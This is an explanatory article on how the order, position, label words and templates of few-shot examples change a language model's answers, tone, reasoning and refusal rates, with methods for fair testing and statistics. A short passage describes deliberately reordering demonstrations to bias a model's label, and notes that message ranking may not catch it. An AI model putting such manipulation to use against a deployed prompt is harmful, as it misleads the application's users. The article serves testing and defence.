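# How the structure of few-shot examples changes a language model's tone, reasoning and compliance

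## Few-shot examples and the parts of their structure

Few-shot prompting sets a task for a language model by putting a few worked examples before the real question in the prompt, which is the whole text the model receives. A shop that wants to sort its product reviews might write out four reviews with the right label beside each, then a fifth without a label, and the model supplies the missing one. The method needs very little data and no retraining, which helps explain its popularity. However, changing the order of the examples or their place in the prompt can change the answer. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of examples from one part of the prompt to another, and a small model, Qwen 1.5B, changed as many as 45.5% of its answers on a news-sorting task. Anyone who relies on such a prompt needs to know how much the output depends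 on the content of the examples and how much on their arrangement.

### How a model gets from a prompt to an answer

A language model extends a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks one of these tokens and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. It produces both one-word labels and ten-page essays this way.

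After its first, general stage of training, a model will continue any text, but not always helpfully. Given a question, it may write four more, as on a quiz sheet. Post-training is the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations, which are lists of messages in which the model plays only the assistant.

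Each message has a role. The user message contains the person's request. The system message comes before it and contains standing instructions from whoever runs the application, such as the task, tone and limits. OpenAI reserves "system" for messages it adds itself and calls the application builder's text a "developer" message, while Cobbina and Zhou, who worked with openly available models, use the term "system prompt". When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks developer messages above user messages, and its own rules above both. But all the messages reach the model as tokens, so examples can go in any of them. Developers can also present examples as a past conversation by including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

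### Learning without a change of weights

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, but examples in a prompt leave them unchanged. Much of the vocabulary for prompting with examples goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model got an instruction and no examples. The one-shot condition added a single example. The few-shot condition added as many as would fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, which was then 2,048 tokens and usually held 10 to 100 examples. The researchers drew the examples at random from each task's training data and separated them with one or two line breaks. Where they could, they chose the number of examples using a development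 set, a group of labelled questions kept separate from those used for the final score.

On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, it rose from 14.4% to 25.3% and then 41.5%. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, because text in the prompt changes the model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call the word "learning" misleading, because the examples may only specify which task the user has in mind. If so, this would partly explain why arrangement matters, since an example's layout helps to identify the task just as its wording does.

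One of the GPT-3 tests shows this effect of layout. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in the plain text indicates that the passage ends after one more word, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, each with a gap, an arrow and the missing word, and GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several examples against 76.2% with none. The zero-shot run used a different format, though, so the ten-point gain combines the effects of the examples and the layout, and these results can't separate them. With one example in the new format, GPT-3 scored 72.5%, lower than with none, and the smallest model in the study lost almost 20% under the few-shot version.

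### A sentiment prompt, part by part

Here is a complete few-shot prompt with four examples.

```
Label the sentiment of each review as Positive or Negative.

Review: The soup was hot and the bread was fresh.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The zip broke on the second day.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Our guide knew every bird in the marsh.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The room smelled of paint and the lift was out of order.
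Sentiment: Negative

Review: The lamp flickers whenever the kettle is on.
Sentiment:
```

| Part | What it is in this prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The opening line |
| Demonstration, or shot | One review together with its label; there are four |
| Label words | "Positive" and "Negative" |
| Field names | "Review:" and "Sentiment:" |
| Separators | The line break between a review and its label, and the blank line between demonstrations |
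| Template | The fixed text around each review and label: field names, separators and line breaks |
| Query | The lamp review, with its sentiment field left empty |

Other writers use other names. Schulhoff and colleagues say "exemplar" for a demonstration and "directive" for the instruction. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of how many examples to give, the same anatomy appears as a formula, which written out in full is

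$$\pi(x, D_k) = I \oplus T(x_1, y_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(x_k, y_k) \oplus Q(x)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, each $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of one demonstration, $D_k$ is the set of $k$ demonstrations, $T$ is the template, $Q(x)$ is the query in matching layout and $\oplus$ means joining text end to end. With $k = 0$ only the instruction and the query remain, which makes a zero-shot prompt.

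The text ends with an empty field where each of the four earlier blocks has a label, so a label is the most likely continuation.

The prompt also has a deliberate flaw, which is that its labels alternate. All four demonstrations fit both "judge the review" and "switch the label every time", but the two rules give different answers for the lamp. A reader would call the review negative, while alternating the labels would make it Positive. Only the instruction rules out the second pattern. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, warns about unintended patterns and advises varying the examples enough that Claude does not pick them up. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* has a similar warning and advises giving clear instructions alongside the examples.

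### What can change while the examples stay the same

Structure means the arrangement of the demonstrations, and content means which demonstrations they are and what they teach. Five changes leave the four reviews, and the judgement on each, untouched:

- Order. The two negative reviews could come first, which would put the two positive ones next to the query. Recency bias is the name for a stronger influence of the demonstrations nearest the query, and order sensitivity for how much a score varies from one order to another.
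- Position in the prompt. The whole block can move while its internal order stays fixed. Cobbina and Zhou compared four places: the start and the end of the system prompt, the start of the user message, and the end of the user message, after the query.
- Label words. "Good" and "Bad" could replace "Positive" and "Negative" throughout, in the instruction as well. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0 because the words carry more meaning.
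- Separators. A row of dashes could stand where the blank lines are.
- Template. The entire frame could become "Q:" and "A:", which Schulhoff and colleagues list among the most common formats, or a pair of tags around each review and each label.

Developers who follow OpenAI's documentation still have to choose where to put few-shot examples, because its pages give different advice. *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, states that examples typically go in the developer message and illustrates this with three tagged product reviews. *Prompting*, another page, recommends keeping examples in user messages.

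Label words are close to the border between structure and content. Replacing "Negative" with "Bad" in every example changes the text but keeps the judgement. Labelling the broken zip example "Positive" changes the content, because it makes the example false.

The number of demonstrations usually counts as structure, but changing it also changes the content. A fifth demonstration adds a new review and shifts the balance of labels from two against two to three against two. Definitions of "few" also vary. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, defines few-shot prompts as having 2 to 10 examples and many-shot prompts as having hundreds to thousands, whereas Brown and colleagues counted up to 100 as few. Many-shot can also mean anything from a few dozen upwards. Sources disagree on how many examples are worth including. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic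 AI* (2026) says performance levels off after four to eight, while Schulhoff and colleagues cite work in which models with long context windows kept improving as examples were added. Adding examples does not stop their order from affecting performance. In the earlier research that *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reviews, extra examples raised performance considerably but did little to reduce its variance.

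The style of the answers also involves both layout and content. Changing the second demonstration to "Negative, because the zip broke" would alter its layout and add a reason.

Practical advice tends to mix structural choices with other choices about the examples. Schulhoff and colleagues name six decisions for the writer of a few-shot prompt: the number of examples, their order, the balance of labels, the correctness of labels, the format, and how closely the examples resemble the query. Only order and format are purely structural. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026), a study of how to make a model write with a chosen emotion, shows how to separate such factors. The researchers varied the source of the examples (human writers, a language model or an existing dataset), then whether the examples covered six emotions or only the target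 one, then their number, from 6 to 60. Finally, they isolated the effect of structure by rearranging the emotions in the sets of 6 and 60.

Three other changes look similar and need separate names. Rewording the instruction, say to "Decide whether each customer was happy", is paraphrase and leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Replacing the soup review with one about a bicycle is selection, even if the new review has the same label and length. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, so that "(A) Negative, (B) Positive" becomes "(A) Positive, (B) Negative", changes the query and not the examples. A similar order effect can go unnoticed in a study of demonstrations. The instruction in the sentiment prompt lists "Positive" before "Negative", and Cobbina and Zhou cite earlier work in which ChatGPT favoured labels that came earlier in a list. A tester who rewrites that line while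 shuffling the reviews could therefore confuse the effects of the two changes.

Cobbina and Zhou keep the instruction, demonstrations and query the same and vary only where the demonstrations appear in the prompt. They define positional bias as the resulting change in performance.

### Tone, reasoning and compliance

A structural change can affect an answer in more than one way. The easiest to count is a changed label, such as Negative becoming Positive. Prediction change is the share of queries whose answer differs between two versions of a prompt, but longer answers need finer distinctions.

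Tone is how an answer sounds. If someone asks a library's chatbot when the building opens, "9 am." and "Good morning! We'd love to see you any time from nine." give the same fact in different tones. A persona is a character or attitude that runs consistently through a model's answers. Anthropic counts examples among the most reliable ways to steer Claude's tone and format, so a change of tone after a change of examples is often what the prompt's author wanted. OpenAI also lets hints in the context override some of its default rules. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing.

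Reasoning is how the model reaches the answer. Schulhoff and colleagues use the example of counting the balls in two baskets that hold three each. A model can reply "6", or it can write that one basket holds 3 balls, so two hold 2 × 3 = 6. Steps written before the final answer make up a chain of thought, and a demonstration that includes them encourages the model to write its own. Both replies are correct, so a score based on the final number would not distinguish them. OpenAI's reasoning models can also produce a hidden chain of thought that developers see in summary at most, so a tester may have only the answer to assess.

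Compliance is whether the model carries out a request at all. Suppose a user asks for a limerick about a colleague's lost umbrella. Given one version of the prompt, the model writes the limerick. Given another, it politely says that it cannot write about private individuals. The compliance rate is the share of requests that a model does not refuse. It does not measure quality, so a limerick that fails to rhyme still counts as compliance. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* uses "format compliance" to mean whether the output keeps to the required form, such as a bare category name. A model can fail at that without refusing anything.

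A higher compliance rate is an improvement only if the model should comply with the requests. OpenAI wants its models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe alternative. A model makes a mistake if it refuses to write the limerick or if it carries out a request in one of those categories.

### Accidental sensitivity and deliberate manipulation

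Suppose the shop's developer sorts the four demonstrations by label while tidying a file. Both positive reviews are now next to the query, and the model starts to label the lamp review Positive. A lamp seller with access to the file could choose the same order on purpose, and the model would receive the same tokens and compute the same probabilities. Manipulation is the deliberate use of the model's sensitivity to order, and the text of the prompt may not reveal that intent.

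The literature often treats accidental and deliberate changes to a prompt separately. Schulhoff and colleagues, for example, discuss prompt hacking under security and prompt sensitivity under another heading. The separation matters less to a tester than it may seem, because an experiment can measure how much a given rearrangement changes the answers regardless of who made it. But an accident produces one more or less random arrangement, while a person with a goal can try hundreds and keep the worst, so an average over random orders is a poor guide to what a determined person could find. To guard against accidents, a developer can keep the layout fixed and retest after every change, but with manipulation it also matters who can alter the examples.

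OpenAI's ranking of messages only partly helps with either. It determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, but reordering a block of examples adds no new instruction, so there may be no conflict to resolve.

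## Setting up a fair test

If the lamp review's label changes after the shop's developer reorders the examples, the developer can't tell from a single query whether the new order caused the change. The provider may have updated the model overnight, or the software may have happened to pick a less likely token. A fair test changes only one feature of the examples' structure. It then measures how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, scores each version of the prompt on a few hundred queries and compares the scores query by query.

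### Fixing the model, the settings and the queries

A name such as "GPT-4" can cover several versions of a model, so the tester should record the exact one. *Understanding contraceptive switching rationales from real world clinical notes*, which used GPT-4 to extract information from medical records, gives the details needed to repeat the test: version "0613", run between 13 and 15 November 2023, with temperature 0, top_p 1 and a limit of 500 tokens per answer. The date is worth recording too, because later updates may change the model's performance. *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions* used answers from one day in September 2024 and lists this possibility among its limitations.

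Temperature and top_p control how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, and higher temperatures make the others more likely to be picked. Top_p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, unless it is set to 1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the expected score. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across them from one third to certainty. At temperature 1 its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gets a question right if that chance is above one half and always gets it wrong if the chance is below, so the expected score is 75%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defends temperature 0 on the grounds that the remaining variation is mostly on items where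 two options are almost equally probable. Both points are sound, but a developer whose application runs at 0.7 needs results for 0.7, which means repeated runs. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore reports three runs of its few-shot prompt on GPT-5. The success rate stayed close to 96%, although the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements.

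A fair test runs every version of the prompt on the same queries and changes only one structural feature between versions. Isolating one feature is difficult because replacing the examples usually changes their order too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, dealt with this by defining a default order. For classification tasks, they grouped the examples by label, sorted the labels alphabetically and then sorted the examples within each label. They defined every other order as a fixed rearrangement of the default, so they could apply the same rearrangement to a new set of examples.

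### Rerunning the unchanged prompt

The noise floor is the amount of change between runs of an identical prompt. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice to test Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 25,282 benchmark questions. Accuracy only changed from 42.43% to 42.45%, but 1.31% of the answers, or about 330, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That share rose to between 2.4% and 2.8% with changes to the hardware, the serving software or the number of processors, none of which should in theory affect the answers.

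Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason for this variation in hosted models. At temperature 0, the difference in rounding matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token changes, every token after it can change too, so long chains of thought can diverge more. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work on reasoning models in which accuracy varied by as much as 9%.

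The effect also depends on the probability the model assigns to each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. Testers who run their own servers can remove this source of noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that does this but slows the model down by 34.35% on average.

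Everyone else has to measure the noise by rerunning the same prompt. Alternating between the original and altered prompts helps, because a busy hour on the server then affects both. One rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of model compression, includes reruns of the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to see how many answers change without compression. If reruns of the sentiment prompt change 3% of the labels and a new order changes 4%, there is little reason to attribute the changes to the order.

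Reruns also check the rest of the procedure, including the scoring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any "effect" is a false alarm, and also tests changes known to have an effect. For the sentiment prompt, the known change could be an instruction to reverse the two labels, since a test that misses it will also miss subtler changes.

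### Measures of sensitivity

Li and colleagues used 10 sets of demonstrations and 10 orders, which makes 100 prompts, and scored each on 500 questions. Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, with $M$ sets and $P$ orders in all. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across orders, averaged over the sets:

$$\sigma_{\text{order}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_M}{M}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of set $i$'s accuracies over all $P$ orders.

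Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across example sets, averaged over the orders:

$$\sigma_{\text{selection}} = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_P}{P}$$

where $t_j$ is the standard deviation of the accuracies that the $M$ sets reach in order $j$.

The ratio $r = \sigma_{\text{selection}} / \sigma_{\text{order}}$ is above 1 when the choice of examples matters more than their order.

Here is a made-up case, too small for a real test, with two sets and three orders.

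| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80% | 82% | 84% | 2.0 points |
| Set B | 76% | 80% | 84% | 4.0 points |
| Standard deviation across sets | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 0 points | |

Order sensitivity is the average of 2.0 and 4.0, which is 3.0 points. Selection sensitivity is the average of 2.8, 1.4 and 0, which is 1.4 points. The ratio of selection to order sensitivity is about 0.47, so order matters roughly twice as much as selection here.

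The best-to-worst spread is simpler:

$$\text{spread}_i = \max_j a_{i,j} - \min_j a_{i,j}$$

It is 4 points for set A and 8 for set B.

Prediction change ignores accuracy and compares the answers themselves. If $\hat{y}_q$ is the answer to query $q$ under the original prompt, $\hat{y}'_q$ the answer under the altered one and $N$ the number of queries, then

$$\text{prediction change} = \frac{\text{number of queries with } \hat{y}_q \neq \hat{y}'_q}{N}$$

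The result depends on which prompt counts as the original. Cobbina and Zhou compare all other positions with the start of the user message. Some studies count only changes between right and wrong answers, not changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) use this narrower count and call the changes flips. They report that including changes between wrong answers would raise their figures for multiple-choice tasks by another 20% to 40%. With only two labels, as in the sentiment prompt, the two counts are the same.

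### Changed answers behind a steady accuracy

Dutta and colleagues compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. Across six compression methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Gains and losses can nearly cancel, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one, because the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best options tends to be smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, on a broad exam-style benchmark, this gap averaged 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily, and a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming right. Rearranging demonstrations could have the same result if it acts as a small random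 disturbance. Gains and losses need not cancel if the new order pulls the model strongly towards one label.

In a hypothetical test with 500 queries, reordering the demonstrations turns 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

| | New order right | New order wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original order right | 300 | 50 |
| Original order wrong | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, even though 100 answers changed. A report that gave only the accuracy would miss a change that would affect a fifth of the shop's reviews.

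Chance rarely produces such an exact balance. Suppose that each query has a 10% chance of a gain, which counts as +1, a 10% chance of a loss, which counts as −1, and otherwise scores 0. The average is 0 and the variance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference in accuracy over 500 queries, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{500}} = 0.02$$

or 2 points. About one test in twenty would show a difference of more than 4 points even if neither order were better. Treating the two runs as if they had used separate queries would give $\sqrt{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / 500}$, or 2.9 points, which is too large because it ignores the 400 queries where the two runs agree. A tester who made this mistake could dismiss a real difference as noise.

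McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the queries whose score changed. If neither order is better, each of them is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a toss of a fair coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 50 losses and 50 gains, the statistic is zero. With 60 losses and 40 gains, accuracy falls by 4 points and the statistic is 4.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.046. The p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if neither order is better. The usual approximation makes it slightly too low here. An exact calculation, which treats each loss or gain as a fair coin toss, gives 0.057, above the customary 0.05 threshold. With 65 losses and 35 gains, the p-value is below 0.004 by either method.

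The exact version needs only the counts $b$ and $c$ and a standard binomial function. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, gives a short recipe. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. Someone who shuffles demonstrations usually wants to detect a change in either direction, which requires the two-sided test.

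Kübler and colleagues disagree with Dutta and colleagues about how much flips matter. Kübler's group found nearly the same share of flips in two compressed models, 8.71% and 9.03%, but only the second had lost more accuracy than chance would explain. They conclude that flips are a poor sign of a worse model, especially since flips also occur when nothing has changed. Dutta's group wants a compressed model to behave like the original, so a flip matters to them even if accuracy holds. A developer who reorders a prompt may care about accuracy or consistent behavior, so it makes sense to report both accuracy and prediction change, with the latter compared to the noise floor.

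The same arithmetic applies to the standard deviation across orders. If scores on 20% of queries differ between any two orders, with gains and losses equally likely, the expected standard deviation over 500 queries is about $\sqrt{0.2/1000}$, or 1.4 points. Some of the variation in any study of this size could therefore be due to chance, and the best order might have no advantage on new queries.

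Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the first kind. On a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest difference that a test could reliably detect at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. At temperature 0, repeated answers are nearly identical, so averaging helps little. The remaining way to reduce the error is to add queries, and in the example above, a standard error of 1 point would take 2,000 of them.

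Those queries should be independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For the same reason, 500 queries run under ten example orders are not 5,000 independent observations.

Ten orders also make 45 pairs, and about two of these would look significant at the 0.05 threshold by chance alone. The tester can correct for the number of comparisons or start with Cochran's Q, which extends the paired test to many versions. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free Python library for such tests, to reanalyse a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction.

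Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. To claim that order makes no practical difference, the tester has to set a margin beforehand and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. *M-GATE* used a margin of 5 points either way when it compared temperature settings. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval extends almost 4 points on each side, so even with this generous margin, the measured difference can be no more than about 1 point.

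### Why spreads from different studies do not compare

The best-to-worst spread is easy to understand, but it grows as the tester tries more orders. If the accuracies of different orders follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is 2 points multiplied by a number that depends only on how many orders the tester tries.

| Orders tried | Multiplier | Expected spread |
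|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 10.0 points |

For the same model and the same sensitivity to order, a study that tried 100 orders would report a spread of about 10 points, and one that tried 10 would report about 6. The standard deviation doesn't tend to grow with the number of orders tried, so it is better for comparing studies. Real accuracies only roughly follow a bell curve, and four demonstrations have just 24 possible orders, so the table shows the approximate size of the problem but can't be used to convert one study's spread into another's.

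If someone might deliberately choose the worst order, the report should still give that order's score on fresh queries and state how many orders the tester tried, because the lowest of 100 scores is partly bad luck.

### Scoring tone, reasoning and refusal

A program can check a sentiment label against an answer key if it can find the label in the reply, but longer answers have no such key. Cobbina and Zhou count a free-form answer as changed if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference answer, moves by more than 0.05. The score is easy to compute and repeatable, but it only measures wording. A friendlier reply with the same opening hours for the library could count as changed, while a wrong hour in a long reply might alter only one word and go unnoticed.

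Human raters can judge qualities that a word count doesn't measure, provided they don't know which prompt produced which answer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*. They took 200 fertility cases from a hospital in Chengdu and gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, each patient's data along with the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan. The model had to write out the reasoning that led from the data to the diagnosis and plan. One prompt had no examples, another had five random ones with brief reasoning, and the third had six that physicians had chosen for variety and written up in detail.

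Two fertility specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, first scored ten cases together to agree on the criteria. Each then rated the answers separately, from 1 to 5 on three scales. The answers were in random order, and the specialists didn't know which prompting strategy had produced each one. GPT-4o rated the same answers by the same criteria.

| Average rating | No examples | Random examples | Chosen examples |
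|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logic and clarity | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.56 |
| Physicians: use of key information | 4.30 | 4.42 | 4.66 |
| Physicians: clinical accuracy | 3.85 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o: logic and clarity | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o: use of key information | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o: clinical accuracy | 3.96 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The physicians rated the chosen examples significantly higher on every scale. GPT-4o gave almost everything a 4, and on logic and clarity it gave all 400 answers from the two few-shot prompts the same mark. It missed some serious differences. In one case that required genetic testing of embryos, the first two prompts produced the conclusion that conventional IVF was sufficient because the man's semen was normal. The testing requires injecting a single sperm into each egg instead, to avoid contamination with other DNA.

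The human ratings also have weaknesses. The physicians' scores were within one point of each other at least 88% of the time, but most scores were 4 or 5, which makes such agreement easy to reach. The names of the strategies were hidden from the physicians, but they may still have noticed the more detailed style that the chosen examples encouraged. The paper's abstract reports no significant gain from random examples over no examples, while its results show significant gains on two of the three scales. The study provides evidence about how to score answers but not about the effect of order, because the three prompts differ in the content, quality and number of their examples.

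GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a newer judge might do better. A tester can check a judge before the main experiment by having it mark some good answers and copies of them with deliberate errors. If both get the same marks, the judge is useless for this purpose, however consistent it is. A few copies padded with empty sentences will show whether it gives longer answers higher marks. When a judge compares two answers side by side, the tester should present each pair in both orders, because the judge is also a language model and the arrangement of its prompt can affect its choice.

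A classifier, a program that sorts replies into categories, can count refusals quickly. The simplest kind searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It would count "I'm sorry about your colleague's umbrella! Here's a limerick" as a refusal, and would miss a refusal that changes the subject without apology. The tester also has to decide in advance how to classify partial answers, such as two lines of the limerick followed by a warning about privacy.

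Even a fairly good classifier distorts comparisons of refusal rates. If it catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 5% of other replies, a rise in the true refusal rate from 10% to 20% is measured as a smaller rise, from 13.5% to 22%. The distortion is worse when the classifier's error rates depend on the prompt. Suppose a new set of examples makes the model more apologetic but no less willing, and the classifier now flags 15% of compliant replies. The true refusal rate is still 10%, but the measured rate rises from 13.5% to 22.5%, so a change in tone looks like a change in compliance. To catch this, people need to label a sample of replies from each version of the prompt by hand, without knowing which version each reply came from, and calculate the classifier's error rates separately for each version.

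## Changing the order and position of examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews, two positive and two negative, from the sentiment dataset SST-2. They tested versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the order, a model's accuracy on new reviews could vary from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to more than 85%, which is comparable to a model trained on the full dataset. Each score came from 256 reviews, so chance would typically move a score near 50% by about 3 points, too little to explain a 35-point gap.

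With most of the bad orders, the models gave far too many reviews the same label. About half of the test reviews were positive, so a model that always answers Positive scores about 50%, even if it could tell positive reviews from negative ones with another prompt. A tester can spot this failure without an answer key by counting how often the model gives each label.

Larger models' scores varied less, but not on every task. On SST-2, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, compared with 78.0% and 10.7 points for the version with 2.7 billion parameters. On Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. These figures pool several sets of examples, so some of the variation comes from the examples themselves. Because of cost, the largest model was tested on only two sets, with 12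 orders of each. With more examples, the GPT-2 models' variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew.

Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model. The rank correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The largest model did so well with every order that 256 reviews were hardly enough to tell the orders apart, which weakens this evidence. No sequence of labels, such as both positives first, did well across models either.

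Order may matter less when the examples closely resemble the query. Lu and colleagues mention an earlier study that picked the examples most similar to each query from a large training set and found that their order made little or no difference.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li and colleagues found that the order of examples affected accuracy almost as much as the choice of examples. They tested 15 models on prompts with 8 to 28 examples, using their grid of ten example sets and ten orders. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 points, or about 14% more, across example sets. Much of the later work on few-shot prompts had concentrated on choosing good examples, on the assumption that their order mattered less.

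| Model | Order sensitivity (points) | Selection sensitivity (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
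| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, is the fourth most sensitive to order in Li and colleagues' figures, behind both DeepSeek models and Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that it seems to be the most sensitive. It has the lowest ratio of the effect of changing the examples to the effect of reordering them, and it is one of only two models for which order mattered more than the choice of examples.

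The averages also hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5 nano's standard deviation across orders was 6.1 points on DBPedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, but only about 1 point on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3 8B's was 8.8 points on DBPedia and near 1 point on four of the other six datasets. In a follow-up experiment, its average accuracy on DBPedia was 32.6%, compared with 77.9% for the smaller Llama 3 3B. Many orders probably made it fail at the task altogether, perhaps because it wrote its labels in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Larger versions were steadier within most model families, but Llama 3 8B shows that this isn't always true.

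The gap between selection sensitivity and order sensitivity also depended on the type of task. Selection sensitivity was on average 9% higher on the five classification datasets, and 46% higher on two sets of maths problems with free-form answers. The design of the experiment may explain part of this difference. Li and colleagues sorted the classification examples by label before rearranging them, so reordering the examples changed the sequence of labels, but using a different set in the same order didn't. Maths problems have no fixed set of labels, so reordering them has no such effect.

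Sampling noise inflates both measures and pushes their ratio towards 1. If chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, as in the earlier example with 500 queries, removing it from both averages (by subtracting the variances) would leave about 1.4 points for order and 1.8 for selection, a ratio of 1.27 instead of 1.14. Chance could then also explain all of the 1.19 points for Qwen2.5 7B. It is therefore plausible that order matters about as much as selection for these models, but the averages make this finding look more precise than it is.

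### Searching for a good order

A developer could try many orders on a development set and keep the best. Li and colleagues tested this with 128 random orders, 1,000 development questions and 500 separate test questions. They compared the chosen order with an average one and with the order that scored highest on the test questions. Trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of that highest score for classification, while free-form answers took 64 to 100 orders to reach over 95%. A development set of about 250 questions worked nearly as well as one of 1,000.

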